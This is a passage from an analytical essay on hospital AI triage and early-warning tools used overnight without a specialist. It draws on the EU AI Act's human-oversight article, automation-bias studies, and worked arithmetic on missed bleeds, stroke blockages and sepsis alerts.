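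With an assistive tool, the reviewer can repeat the task and compare results. Nobody on a ward will recalculate a deterioration score, so the nurse has to compare the score with the patient's condition, and this is where information independent of the score matters most. When a tool decides autonomously, no clinician checks each result before it takes effect. People can still monitor results over many patients and switch the tool off, but the next patient's safety depends on the software.

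The flag in the hypothetical hospital moves between these levels as the staff change. It is assistive for the radiologist, who reads the scan herself. It gives an emergency physician who cannot read the scan information that she cannot reproduce. If she discharges a patient only because there is no flag, the software has in effect made the decision.

### What Article 14 requires

The main EU legal provision on this subject is Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, expect most clinical AI tools to fall into that category. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers (the Act's term for manufacturers) to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks in intended use and in reasonably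 foreseeable misuse, such as emergency physicians' reliance on flags at night.

The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The manufacturer can build them into the product, specify them for the hospital to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the manufacturer must enable the people who oversee the system to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
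- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

This list covers competence and authority well, but the other conditions less fully. Monitoring implies that somebody can see the output, but the list does not explicitly require independent information or set a deadline for review. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where Article 14 generally forbids any action or decision based on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The article does not require even one clinician to check a medical result before somebody acts on it, so Article 14 alone cannot establish whether a review at 08:00 is adequate.

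In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) identify another weakness. The manufacturer has to enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias arises in the hospital, where workload and working conditions influence it. They also doubt that the duty would be easy to enforce, since proving automation bias often requires knowing what the correct decision would have been. Article 26 separately requires the hospital to assign oversight to competent people with authority and support.

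None of this binds makers of medical devices yet. The EU has postponed the date for high-risk systems, which Dennstädt and colleagues give as August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation. The law firm CMS lists medical devices among these products.

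### How often reviewers accept wrong results

In most experiments on automation bias, clinicians see the system's output, have the case in front of them and can answer as they like. These experiments come close to meeting all five conditions, so they show how much error clinicians still miss under nearly full oversight.

The starkest figures come from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment, in which nine readers each assessed 20 MRI scans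 of the brain's arteries twice, once with AI findings and once without. The table gives the results by experience. The last two columns cover scans on which the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, without AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, with false AI finding |
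|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The mammography figures compare readers' accuracy when the AI's suggestions were wrong with their accuracy when the suggestions were right, so the drop includes the loss of good advice as well as the harm from bad advice. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The aneurysm experiment has a better comparison because the same readers also worked without AI, but only nine took part. Very experienced readers lost much of their accuracy in the mammography study but were unaffected in the aneurysm experiment. Inexperienced readers were the most vulnerable in both.

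Written AI advice can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For one group, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other scored 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it did not measure whether physicians given the flawed recommendations did worse than they would have without any.

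Other results are milder. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw the AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they abandoned a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice, and in 29 they corrected a mistake after seeing the AI's estimate. The 7% is out of all assessments, including those with correct advice, so the rate when the advice was wrong must be higher. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university account of a study in Nature Medicine with nearly 800 participants, reports that primary care physicians judging skin conditions stayed accurate even when the AI was wrong, but medical students were more easily misled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how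 accountable people are.

A missing AI result can also affect clinicians' decisions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) examined clinicians' treatment decisions in acute respiratory failure. Inaccurate AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 50%, significantly below their accuracy without AI. Withholding those predictions raised accuracy only to 55% and made clinicians more likely to leave patients who needed treatment untreated. This effect appeared in clinicians without AI experience. The result fits the FDA's concern that people may do nothing because no prompt appeared.

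Oversight also fails when clinicians reject good advice. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which clinicians ignored correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. A clinician who dismissed every flag would avoid automation bias but miss the bleeds the software had found.

None of these experiments compared tired staff with rested staff, or night shifts with day shifts. *Stuck on Suggestions* comes closest, because it tested time pressure. Experts accepted wrong advice about equally often with or without time pressure, at roughly 7%, but their estimates were further from the truth under pressure. It is unknown whether a nurse at the end of a twelve-hour night would behave the same way. There is some reason to expect more deference at night. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI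 in medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, and a doctor without a specialist nearby has fewer ways to verify it.

### Training and judging first

Training may help clinicians resist automation bias, but completing a course is weak evidence that a reviewer will catch errors. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output, and the wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unknown whether they would have done even worse without the course.

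Reminders at the moment of decision have better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, describes a trial in which 72 physicians trained to use AI worked through six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of them deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, three other language models produced the case ratings, so a hospital that copied the method would be using software to check software, and its staff could come to trust a green light as uncritically as the recommendation itself.

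Clinical experience seems to protect against automation bias more reliably than a short course on AI. Besides the two imaging experiments and the skin study, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found, in a simulation with 20 radiology residents, that those at the higher level of training had much lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), though the sample is too small for the exact figure to be reliable. This is a concern for hospitals that leave their most junior staff in charge at night.

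The other common proposal is for clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. The study that Columbia DBMI describes supports this, because participants, including physicians, deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first. But judging first does not remove the bias. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* showed it even though they had already committed to an estimate. Participants in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* also interpreted X-rays before receiving the AI's opinion. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8, or by 9.6 among students.

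The best direct test found no overall advantage in having physicians judge a case before seeing the AI's analysis. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, and physicians using only conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. The group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

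This weakens the proposal less than it appears to. The AI in that trial performed at least as well as the physicians using it, so deferring to it usually helped. Judging first is meant to help clinicians catch the AI's errors, and the trial did not plant errors to test that. It did show that physicians' answers can influence the AI's. When physicians answered first, their answers went into the AI, and in 48% of a sample of those cases all three of the physician's initial diagnoses reappeared in the AI's supposedly independent list, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A language-model assistant should therefore complete its analysis before it receives the clinician's opinion. Image triage software avoids this problem because it analyses the scan without receiving anyone's opinion of it.

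Forming a judgment before seeing the software's output also takes effort. *Co-Defining Transparency* notes that software is less convenient to use when it forces people to think before they accept its advice, and a doctor covering several wards at night has a strong incentive to click through the extra steps. Most importantly, the reviewer needs evidence to judge. A radiologist at home can record her reading of a head scan before the flag appears on her screen, and a ward nurse can record how ill a patient looks before opening the sepsis score. But an emergency physician who sees only the flag has no images on which to base a first opinion.

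## Why a tool that works under supervision can fail without it

During the day, a radiologist working through the list of scans finds most of the bleeds the software misses. An emergency physician who cannot read head scans cannot correct those misses, so many more errors can reach patients at night even if the software performs just as well.

### The arithmetic of uncorrected errors

The rate of bleeds that both the tool and its reviewer fail to catch in time is:

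Uncorrected misses = prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) × (1 − c)

Here c is the chance that a reviewer catches a bleed the tool has missed, early enough to prevent harm. If 50 of 1,000 head scans show bleeding, a tool with 90% sensitivity misses 5 of them. If a radiologist promptly reads every scan and c is 0.95, an average of 0.25 misses stay uncorrected, or one in every 4,000 scans. If nobody reads the unflagged scans until the patients have gone home, c is 0 and all 5 misses stay uncorrected, which is twenty times as many with the same software.

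Between these extremes, c depends on whether a competent person opens the scan in time and recognises the bleed. Suppose the emergency physician in the hypothetical hospital asks the radiologist to read one in five unflagged scans, and the radiologist recognises 95% of the bleeds on them. Then c is 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, and about 4 of the 5 misses stay uncorrected. This assumes the physician picks the scans at random. In practice she would ask about the patients who worry her, so c should be higher, but a patient with a small bleed may not worry anybody.

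False flags also do more harm without supervision. At 90% specificity, the tool flags 95 of the 950 scans without bleeding. With the 45 correct flags, that makes 140 flags and a positive predictive value of 32%. If only 25 of the 1,000 patients are bleeding, that value falls to about 19%. A radiologist can dismiss most false flags quickly by looking at the scan. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, which covers 3,902 emergency head scans, describes them as often easy for human readers to dismiss.

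Recognising a false flag takes some training. Of the 101 false flags in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, 35 came from thickened membranes around the brain, 16 from dense tumours or other masses, and 10 from calcium deposits. All of these can look as bright as fresh blood on a CT scan. An emergency physician who sees only the flag cannot tell them from a bleed, and might send a patient to a neurosurgical centre or stop a blood thinner that the patient needs.

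### Why the hardest cases escape both

A radiologist who finds 95% of all bleeds will find less than 95% of the bleeds that the software misses, because those are harder than average. In the example above, she misses 2.5 of the 50 bleeds. If her errors were independent of the software's, only 0.25 of her misses would be among the 5 bleeds that the software misses. But if half of her misses are bleeds that the software also missed, they both miss 1.25 of those 5, and c is 0.75 instead of 0.95.

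| Review of the unflagged scans | c | Uncorrected misses per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reads all of them promptly, errors unrelated to the tool's | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Radiologist reads all of them promptly, half of her misses shared with the tool | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Radiologist promptly reads one in five, errors unrelated to the tool's | 0.19 | about 4 |
| Nobody reads them in time | 0 | 5 |

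An overlap of one half is realistic. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents*, the residents (radiologists in training) missed 12 bleeds, and the software flagged only 6 of them. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study at a French trauma centre, included 21 bleeds on night-shift scans. The software missed two, and the residents caught one of them. These are far too few cases to estimate c, but they fit the same pattern.

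Part of the explanation is that many of the bleeds that radiologists and software miss are small. Kundisch, Hönning and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, ran Aidoc's triage software on 4,946 emergency head scans from 18 hospitals in a German teleradiology network. Of the 29 bleeds missing from the radiology reports, 20 were under 5 mm across, as were 16 of the 33 that the software missed. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, from a UK teleradiology company, classes eight of nine missed bleeds on the brain's surface as small or tiny. Similarly, in stroke imaging, *Utility of automated CT perfusion software in acute ischemic stroke* notes that human readers find blockages harder to see in medium-sized arteries than in large ones, and that this may matter most at night, when neuroradiologists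 are scarce.

Other fields show the same overlap. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites evidence from breast screening that lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. Human readers also share errors. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a cancer diagnosis experiment, majority votes by readers without AI were right 70.5% of the time, but would have been right 75.6% of the time if the readers' errors had been independent. In the comparison of three algorithms, at least one algorithm flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, and a second radiologist found only 16 of them.

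Automation bias may lower c further, because a reviewer who sees that a scan is unflagged may look less carefully. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants wrongly agreed with the AI in 7.8% of clear-cut cases, and each time, the AI had missed disease. The AI raised no false alarms in the clear-cut cases, so the experiment could not test whether people accept false alarms as readily.

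However, the software's misses and the radiologists' misses overlap only partly. In the German network, the software's were often just under the top of the skull, while the radiologists' were more often deep in the brain tissue or beside the fold between the brain's two halves, so software and radiologist together find more than either does alone.

Hospitals can rarely look up how large the overlap is for their own tool. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* found no reporting standard that requires developers to publish it, and studies in which specialists review only the disagreements, like the Northwell aneurysm study, cannot measure it. Kundisch and colleagues used the same design, so every software miss they counted was one that the radiologist had caught, which makes c look like 100%. They consider it extremely unlikely that both would miss a bleed, which is hard to reconcile with the six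 bleeds that both the software and the residents missed in the other study.

### Stroke software mistaken for a diagnosis

FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to health care providers dated 11 April, warns about unsupervised reliance on triage software for strokes caused by a large vessel occlusion. This is a blockage of one of the brain's large arteries, which specialists can sometimes remove through a catheter if they reach the patient soon enough.

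FDA wrote that real-world use suggested providers might not know what this software was for. The agency reminded them that it can neither diagnose nor rule out a blockage, and told them to find out which arteries each product covers, because a product may not be designed or tested for all of them. Using the software to make a diagnosis, or on arteries it wasn't designed for, could delay or prevent treatment. FDA mentioned no particular injury and gave no count of hospitals, so the letter is evidence of the agency's concern but not of how often the misuse happened.

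On 26 July 2023, FDA added a reference to a new study and left its recommendations unchanged. That study, *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Triage and Notification* (Kunst, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), examined two FDA-cleared products, each at a different US stroke centre. It retrospectively compared the software's results on consecutive emergency stroke scans with the original radiology reports. The artery groups in the table start with the largest artery and end with the most inclusive group. The internal carotid artery brings blood into the brain, M1 is the first segment of the middle cerebral artery, and M2 is the next segment, after the artery divides.

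| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 704 | 642 |
| Scans without a software result | 79 (11%) | 20 (3%) |
| Sensitivity reported by the manufacturer | 97% | 87.8% |
| Sensitivity, internal carotid and M1 | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| Sensitivity, M2 included | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Sensitivity, all first-part arteries included | 59.9% | 59.4% |

At both hospitals, the software left about two in five blockages unflagged when Kunst and colleagues counted all these arteries. Scope explains some of this, since hospital A's manufacturer reported results only for the carotid and middle cerebral arteries, and hospital B's did not specify the segments. But a physician looking at a phone at night does not know in advance which artery is blocked, so "no flag" may mean that the arteries are clear, that the software missed a blockage, or that the blockage is somewhere the software does not check.

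The American College of Radiology (2023), whose members took part in the FDA-funded study, reported that manufacturers' mobile apps showed clinicians the software's results almost immediately, with little or no warning that they were for triage only. Clinicians could then act before a radiologist had checked the result, and the college was especially concerned about hospitals without real-time expert readings. The study's accuracy figures do not show how often this happened, because they compare the software with radiologists' reports, not with clinicians' decisions. The figures may also slightly overstate the software's accuracy, since a blockage that the radiologist missed did not count against it.

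The letter and the study are both dated now, and later products cover more arteries. *Commercial AI Model Diagnostic Accuracy for Intracranial Large- and Medium-Vessel Occlusion* (Andersson, Hansen and Wassélius, 2026) tested an Aidoc product designed for both large and medium-sized arteries on 3,031 scans from a ten-hospital region in 2024. Its sensitivity was 92.8% for large arteries and 76.1% for medium ones, compared with 87.0% and 79.2% for the radiology reports. Neither difference between the product and the reports was statistically significant.

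On these figures the software is about as good as the radiologists, but the two missed different blockages. Of the 218 blockages within the product's intended use, the software found 178 and the radiologists 177, and the software found 42 that the radiologists had missed. The radiologists must have reported nearly all of the 40 that the software missed, because the researchers reread only scans that one or the other had marked as positive or doubtful. A hospital that relied on the software alone would have missed almost a fifth of the blockages found by using both.

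*Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion* (Susanti, Cuandra and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 studies of 10,937 patients and found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%, but sensitivity for M2 blockages alone ranged from 13% to 86%. Only one of the studies, *Evaluation of CINA® LVO artificial intelligence software*, measured performance in the arteries at the back of the brain. The software detected none of the blockages there, which its developers had not trained it to find.

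Susanti and colleagues conclude that a physician should re-examine every case the software passes as negative, partly because the pooled negative likelihood ratio, 0.14, was not statistically significant. This ratio is the factor by which a missing flag multiplies the odds of a blockage, so a value of 1 would make a missing flag uninformative. Their reported interval, 0.03 to 0.25, is well below 1, so a missing flag does lower the odds on average. Their advice is still right, because a missing flag does not lower the odds enough to make the physician's review unnecessary.

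In the earlier example, the tool leaves 860 of the 1,000 head scans unflagged, and 5 of those show bleeding. A missing flag therefore lowers the probability of a bleed from 5% to about 0.6% for an average patient. But if a patient is confused after a fall and the physician thinks there is a 40% chance of bleeding, a missing flag lowers it only to about 7%, a risk at which few physicians would knowingly send the patient home.

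### Thresholds chosen for a supervised tool

This kind of software usually calculates a score for each scan or patient and raises a flag when the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and the harm from a missed case depends on whether someone will catch it.

Suppose a false flag does 1 unit of harm, a miss that the radiologist soon corrects does 4 because of the delay, and an uncorrected miss does 100. If the score is an accurate probability, the tool should flag a scan whenever that probability exceeds the harm from a false flag divided by the combined harm from a false flag and a miss. When the radiologist soon corrects 95% of misses (c = 0.95), a miss does 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 100 = 8.8 units of harm on average, so the threshold should be about 10%. When the radiologist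 corrects none (c = 0), a miss does 100 units of harm and the threshold should be about 1%.

Lowering the threshold at night isn't always right, because a false flag also costs more when nobody can dismiss it by looking at the scan. If it leads to an unnecessary ambulance transfer and costs 10 units, the best threshold goes back up to 9%. These costs are invented, and they show only that a threshold chosen for supervised use may not be right without supervision.

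Real products balance missed findings against false alarms very differently. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* gives counts for three tools used to detect brain bleeds in routine practice over more than 15 months. One missed 15 of 580 bleeds (2.6%) but wrongly flagged about a quarter of the scans without bleeding. Another missed 19 of 283 bleeds (6.7%) and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the scans without bleeding. They processed different scans, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. A hospital with a radiologist on duty might reasonably prefer the tool with fewer false alarms, but its higher miss rate could be a bigger problem on a night when no radiologist is there to catch the bleeds it misses.

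A sepsis alert in Houston shows how much clinicians can compensate for a tool with low sensitivity. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in 2023. The departments used version 1 of the model and Epic's recommended alert threshold. Only 550 of 3,730 patients with sepsis had an alert in the six hours before sepsis began, a sensitivity of 14.7%, and 7.6% of alerts were correct on that measure. Clinicians treated sepsis without any alert in 3,180 visits.

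The alert could have missed more patients than the study recorded, because Ostermayer and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if somebody had ordered blood cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis neither the software nor the staff recognised would not be counted as a miss. The alert's negative predictive value of 97.7% is not reassuring, because sepsis was so rare in these departments that a random alert, simulated for comparison, scored 98%.

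Ostermayer and colleagues suggest testing different thresholds for nurses and for physicians. The same reasoning would apply to day and night staff. Their figures come from one version of one product in one county's hospitals, and later versions may perform better.

### Night patients and night scans

A tool may also perform differently at night because the patients and scans differ. This most affects positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT* describes software that looks for signs of a blocked artery on a plain CT scan. At specialised stroke centres, where about two thirds of the patients had a blockage, 92% of positive results were correct. By the paper's calculation, the same sensitivity and specificity would make 71.5% correct if 30% of patients had a blockage. If 10% did, about 39% would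 be correct. A small hospital that scans anyone with a headache or dizziness overnight could easily have a blockage rate near 10%.

Sensitivity and specificity can also change if different kinds of patients come in at night. In *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment*, software for detecting brain bleeds wrongly flagged 15.4% of scans without bleeding, all from patients who had just had a clot removed. In the UK teleradiology audit, the most common cause of false flags was patients moving during the scan, which accounted for 21 of 69. Mabit and colleagues report that, in their experience, their tool did less well in patients with metal implants from brain surgery.

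The direct evidence on night scans is more reassuring. Mabit and colleagues analysed 682 scans of injured patients, including 164 from the night shift, between midnight and 08:30. Bleeding was present in 12.8% of the night scans and 14.4% of all scans. The software's sensitivity was 90.5% at night and 88.8% overall, and its specificity was 95.8% at night and 92.1% overall. Because only 21 night scans showed bleeding, the true sensitivity at night could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 97%, but there is no sign here that the software performs worse at night.

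Kundisch and colleagues likewise found no significant link between the software's errors and the type of scanner or the hospital, although the scanners ranged from a mobile six-row model to a modern 192-row one. With only 33 software misses, they could have detected only a large difference. For tools that read images, losing the reviewer therefore seems more dangerous than a change of patients and equipment.

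Deterioration and sepsis scores are more vulnerable because they depend on staff to supply the data. If a ward takes most of its blood samples in the morning, a score calculated at 03:00 uses results that are most of a day old. If a nurse with too many patients skips a set of observations, the score may stay low because nobody has measured the change.

### Scans without a result

Software sometimes produces no result, because the patient moved, the scan used the wrong settings or the images never arrived. This happened with 3% of scans at one of the two US stroke centres and 11% at the other. Andersson and colleagues found that it happened with 7.5% of scans, even with a newer product. At the French trauma centre, 67 of 819 scans of injured patients (8%) had no software report.

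Researchers usually leave such scans out when they calculate sensitivity, so the published figure covers only scans that the software processed. In the example of 1,000 scans, a failure rate of 7.5% would affect about 4 of the 50 bleeds, if bleeds were as likely on the unprocessed scans as on the others. The tool would miss about 5 of the remaining 46, so more than 8 patients with bleeding would go unflagged, instead of 5.

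By day, a radiologist reads an unprocessed scan like any other and may not notice that the software failed. At night, the consequences depend on what the screen in the emergency department shows. The French hospital's software filed a "no findings" report when it detected nothing, so staff could tell from a missing report that the software had not completed its analysis. If a screen shows only flags, a scan the software never processed looks the same as one it passed as normal. Software that checks whether a scan is suitable helps only if the physician can see the result.

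### Alerts and outages that nobody notices

An alert has no effect until it reaches somebody who can act on it. In the hypothetical hospital, a correct flag at 02:00 moves a scan to the top of a sleeping radiologist's list. The Houston sepsis alert appeared only when a clinician opened the patient's record. During the day, nurses, doctors and pharmacists open records constantly. At night, hours may pass before anybody opens the record of a patient who seems to be sleeping peacefully, and an early warning would be most useful for a patient like that.

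Staff may also stop paying attention to alerts that do reach them. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, a review, reports that image triage software can produce false alerts in 20–30% of cases in routine use, and that clinicians can become desensitised to them. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study in which a false flag lengthened a radiologist's median reading time by 1 minute 14 seconds. At that rate, the 95 false flags in the example would add about two hours for every 1,000 scans. Although each delay was short, the researchers still thought the inefficiency might outweigh the benefit in busy departments with few bleeds. A doctor who is covering several wards and cannot read the scans has to ring someone to resolve each false alarm, which takes longer and gives her more reason to start ignoring the alerts.

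The opposite problem occurs when the connection between the scanner and the software fails. Flags stop arriving, and staff have to notice their absence. The example tool flags 14% of scans. If the hospital takes 40 head scans during the day, the chance that a working tool flags none of them is about 0.2% (0.86 to the power of 40), so a day without flags would make a radiologist suspicious. If it takes ten scans overnight, the chance is about 22%, or more than one night a week on average, so a night without flags gives staff no reason to suspect an outage. The emergency physician may assume from the lack of flags that all ten scans are normal.

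Nobody knows how common such failures are. Pennic (2026), in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*, reports that ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, expanded its problem reporting network in August to collect and investigate AI errors because data on them are lacking. According to Taylor (2026), in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, health care providers can now submit AI-related risks. This should help with visible malfunctions, but less with silent ones, because a person has to notice a failure before reporting it.

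### How human safeguards weaken at night

Human review may be weaker at night, even in hospitals that keep it. In the German network, Kundisch and colleagues found that 25 of the 29 bleeds missing from radiology reports (85%, by their figure) dated from outside regular working hours. That share is weaker evidence than it looks, because the hours they counted as on-call, weekends and weekdays from 16:31 to 07:30, make up about 123 of the 168 hours in a week, or 73%.

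If emergency scans were spread evenly over the week, about 21 of the 29 misses would have fallen in on-call shifts by chance. The actual number was four higher, and random variation would produce an excess at least that large about 8% of the time. Judging whether on-call radiologists did worse requires the share of scans taken during those shifts, which Kundisch and colleagues describe only as the majority. If it was 86%, on-call radiologists were no worse than their daytime colleagues, but if it was 60%, they missed bleeds at a much higher rate per scan.

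The 29 misses also include only bleeds that the software caught, so the count leaves out any that both the software and the person writing the report overlooked at night. Experience made little difference among the trained readers who wrote the reports. Neuroradiologists missed about 10% of bleeds, other consultants 11% and residents 10%. Clinicians judged 16 of the 29 misses serious enough that the patient would normally have stayed under observation for one to three days. The researchers found no death due to a missed bleed among the 29 patients.

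The small overnight rise in major discrepancies for advanced imaging, mentioned earlier, comes from a much larger American study. Pearson's *Radiologist accuracy takes a hit overnight, especially with advanced imaging exams* describes how Indiana University researchers compared remote radiologists' preliminary readings of 5.9 million examinations with the final reports from the hospitals' own radiologists. The researchers recommend leaving advanced scans until the day where possible, but a scan for a suspected brain bleed can't wait.

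The discrepancy rate was about 50% higher overnight than during the day, but this amounts to 8 extra discrepancies per 10,000 scans. The remote readers all had subspecialty training, so this is close to the best cover a hospital can buy at night. A small drop in such a reader's accuracy overnight lowers c very slightly, but c can fall to zero if the hospital has no reader at all. The study cannot show whether tiredness caused the difference, because patients who need an advanced scan at 03:00 may be sicker and their scans harder to interpret.

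Supervision of ward care can also depend on the time of day. Many hospitals have rapid response teams, which ward staff call when a patient is deteriorating. In *Impact of nighttime Rapid Response Team activation on outcomes of hospitalized patients*, Fernando, Reardon and colleagues (2018) studied the first call for each of 6,023 patients at two Ottawa hospitals. An intensive care specialist led the team by day, but from 17:00 to 08:00 a resident led it while the specialist was on call at home.

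Of the patients the team was called to at night, 32.0% later died in hospital, compared with 29.6% by day. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of death were 34% higher at night. The team took a median of five minutes to arrive at any hour, but staff called it within an hour of the first worrying sign for 73.2% of patients at night, compared with 81.0% by day. The delay suggests that some night staff noticed deterioration late. A good early-warning score could therefore help at night, but staff who notice deterioration late may not correct a bad score.

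The odds ratio's reported confidence interval, 1.26 to 1.40, implies a p-value far smaller than the reported 0.02, so one of the two is probably wrong. When Fernando and colleagues excluded patients who went to intensive care, the difference in mortality disappeared. They could adjust only for what the hospitals had recorded, and patients who deteriorate at night may differ in other ways. The night team also had a less senior leader, the wards had fewer nurses, and the risk was highest around shift changes, so the study cannot separate these causes. The study did not involve an AI tool.

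Mabit and colleagues come closest to testing a tool alongside its night-time reviewer. At their hospital, residents read the night scans without seeing the software's results, and a senior radiologist reviewed both in the morning. The residents found 18 of the 21 bleeds, the software found 19, and together they found 20. Mabit and colleagues suggest that a hospital could therefore postpone the senior radiologist's review of scans after a head injury, which is the opposite of the lesson FDA drew about strokes.

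The combined result was calculated, since no resident worked with the software at night. The calculation assumes that the residents would have dismissed every false flag the software raised and accepted every correct one, because otherwise the combined specificity could not equal the residents' own 99.3%. Experiments on automation bias give little reason to expect that. The proposal also keeps a trained reader on every scan, and the emergency physician in the hypothetical hospital is not one.

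None of these studies measured what happens when a hospital removes the reviewer and changes nothing else. To estimate c at night, researchers would need specialists to reread every overnight scan, including those that both the software and the first reader passed as normal. They would also need to record when the first reader opened each scan and what the emergency team had already done by then.

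## Whether use without the usual specialist can be justified

Without a direct measurement of what happens when the specialist leaves and the software stays on, a hospital has to defend such use with indirect evidence. The best argument for it has four premises:

1. At night, the real alternative to the tool is no specialist at all.
2. The staff on duty do at least as well with the tool as without it.
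3. The day team can correct errors in the morning, before they do lasting harm.
4. Results from daytime tests also hold at night.

If all four premises are true, switching the tool off in the evening makes patients no safer on average and may make them less safe. Whether each premise is true depends on the task, the staff and the hospital, so the argument can hold for one tool but not for another in the same hospital.

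### Is the alternative really no specialist?

In the hypothetical hospital, the first premise, that no specialist is available, is false. A radiologist on call at home will open the images if somebody rings, so the alternative to using the tool is calling the radiologist. Other hospitals can roster trainees or buy remote readings. When managers say that no specialist is available, they often mean that they have decided not to pay for one or not to wake one, and a tool that seems to replace the specialist makes that decision easier to repeat.

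Supporters of the tool can reply that calls have drawbacks too, and that a flag helps the physician decide when to make one. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 head scans show bleeds and that the tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Suppose also that the emergency physician, judging from the patient alone, would worry about 70% of patients who are bleeding and 20% of those who are not, and that the radiologist recognises 95% of the bleeds on the scans she opens. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the physician's worry, the flag and the radiologist's errors as independent.

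| When the physician rings the radiologist | Calls per 1,000 scans | Bleeds found in time |
|---|---|---|
| When she is worried | 225 | 33 |
| When the tool flags the scan | 140 | 43 |
| When she is worried or the tool flags the scan | about 315 | 46 |
| For every scan | 1,000 | 47 or 48 |

On a night with ten scans, a physician who rings about every patient makes ten calls. If she rings only about patients who worry her or whom the tool flags, she makes about three calls and finds nearly as many bleeds. Even if a missing flag halved her worry about unflagged patients, she and the radiologist would still find about 44 bleeds, compared with 33 without the tool. The independence assumption is generous to the tool, because small bleeds are harder for everybody to detect, but the gap is wide enough that some correction would not close it.

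This is a good case for leaving the tool on, but the benefit depends on being able to reach a radiologist by telephone. Where that isn't possible, a flag can only lead to a transfer, or to treatment by someone who cannot confirm the finding. A few US emergency departments lack even a round-the-clock voice link to a physician. In those departments the first premise is true, and the case for the tool depends on the other three.

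### Do the staff do better with the tool?

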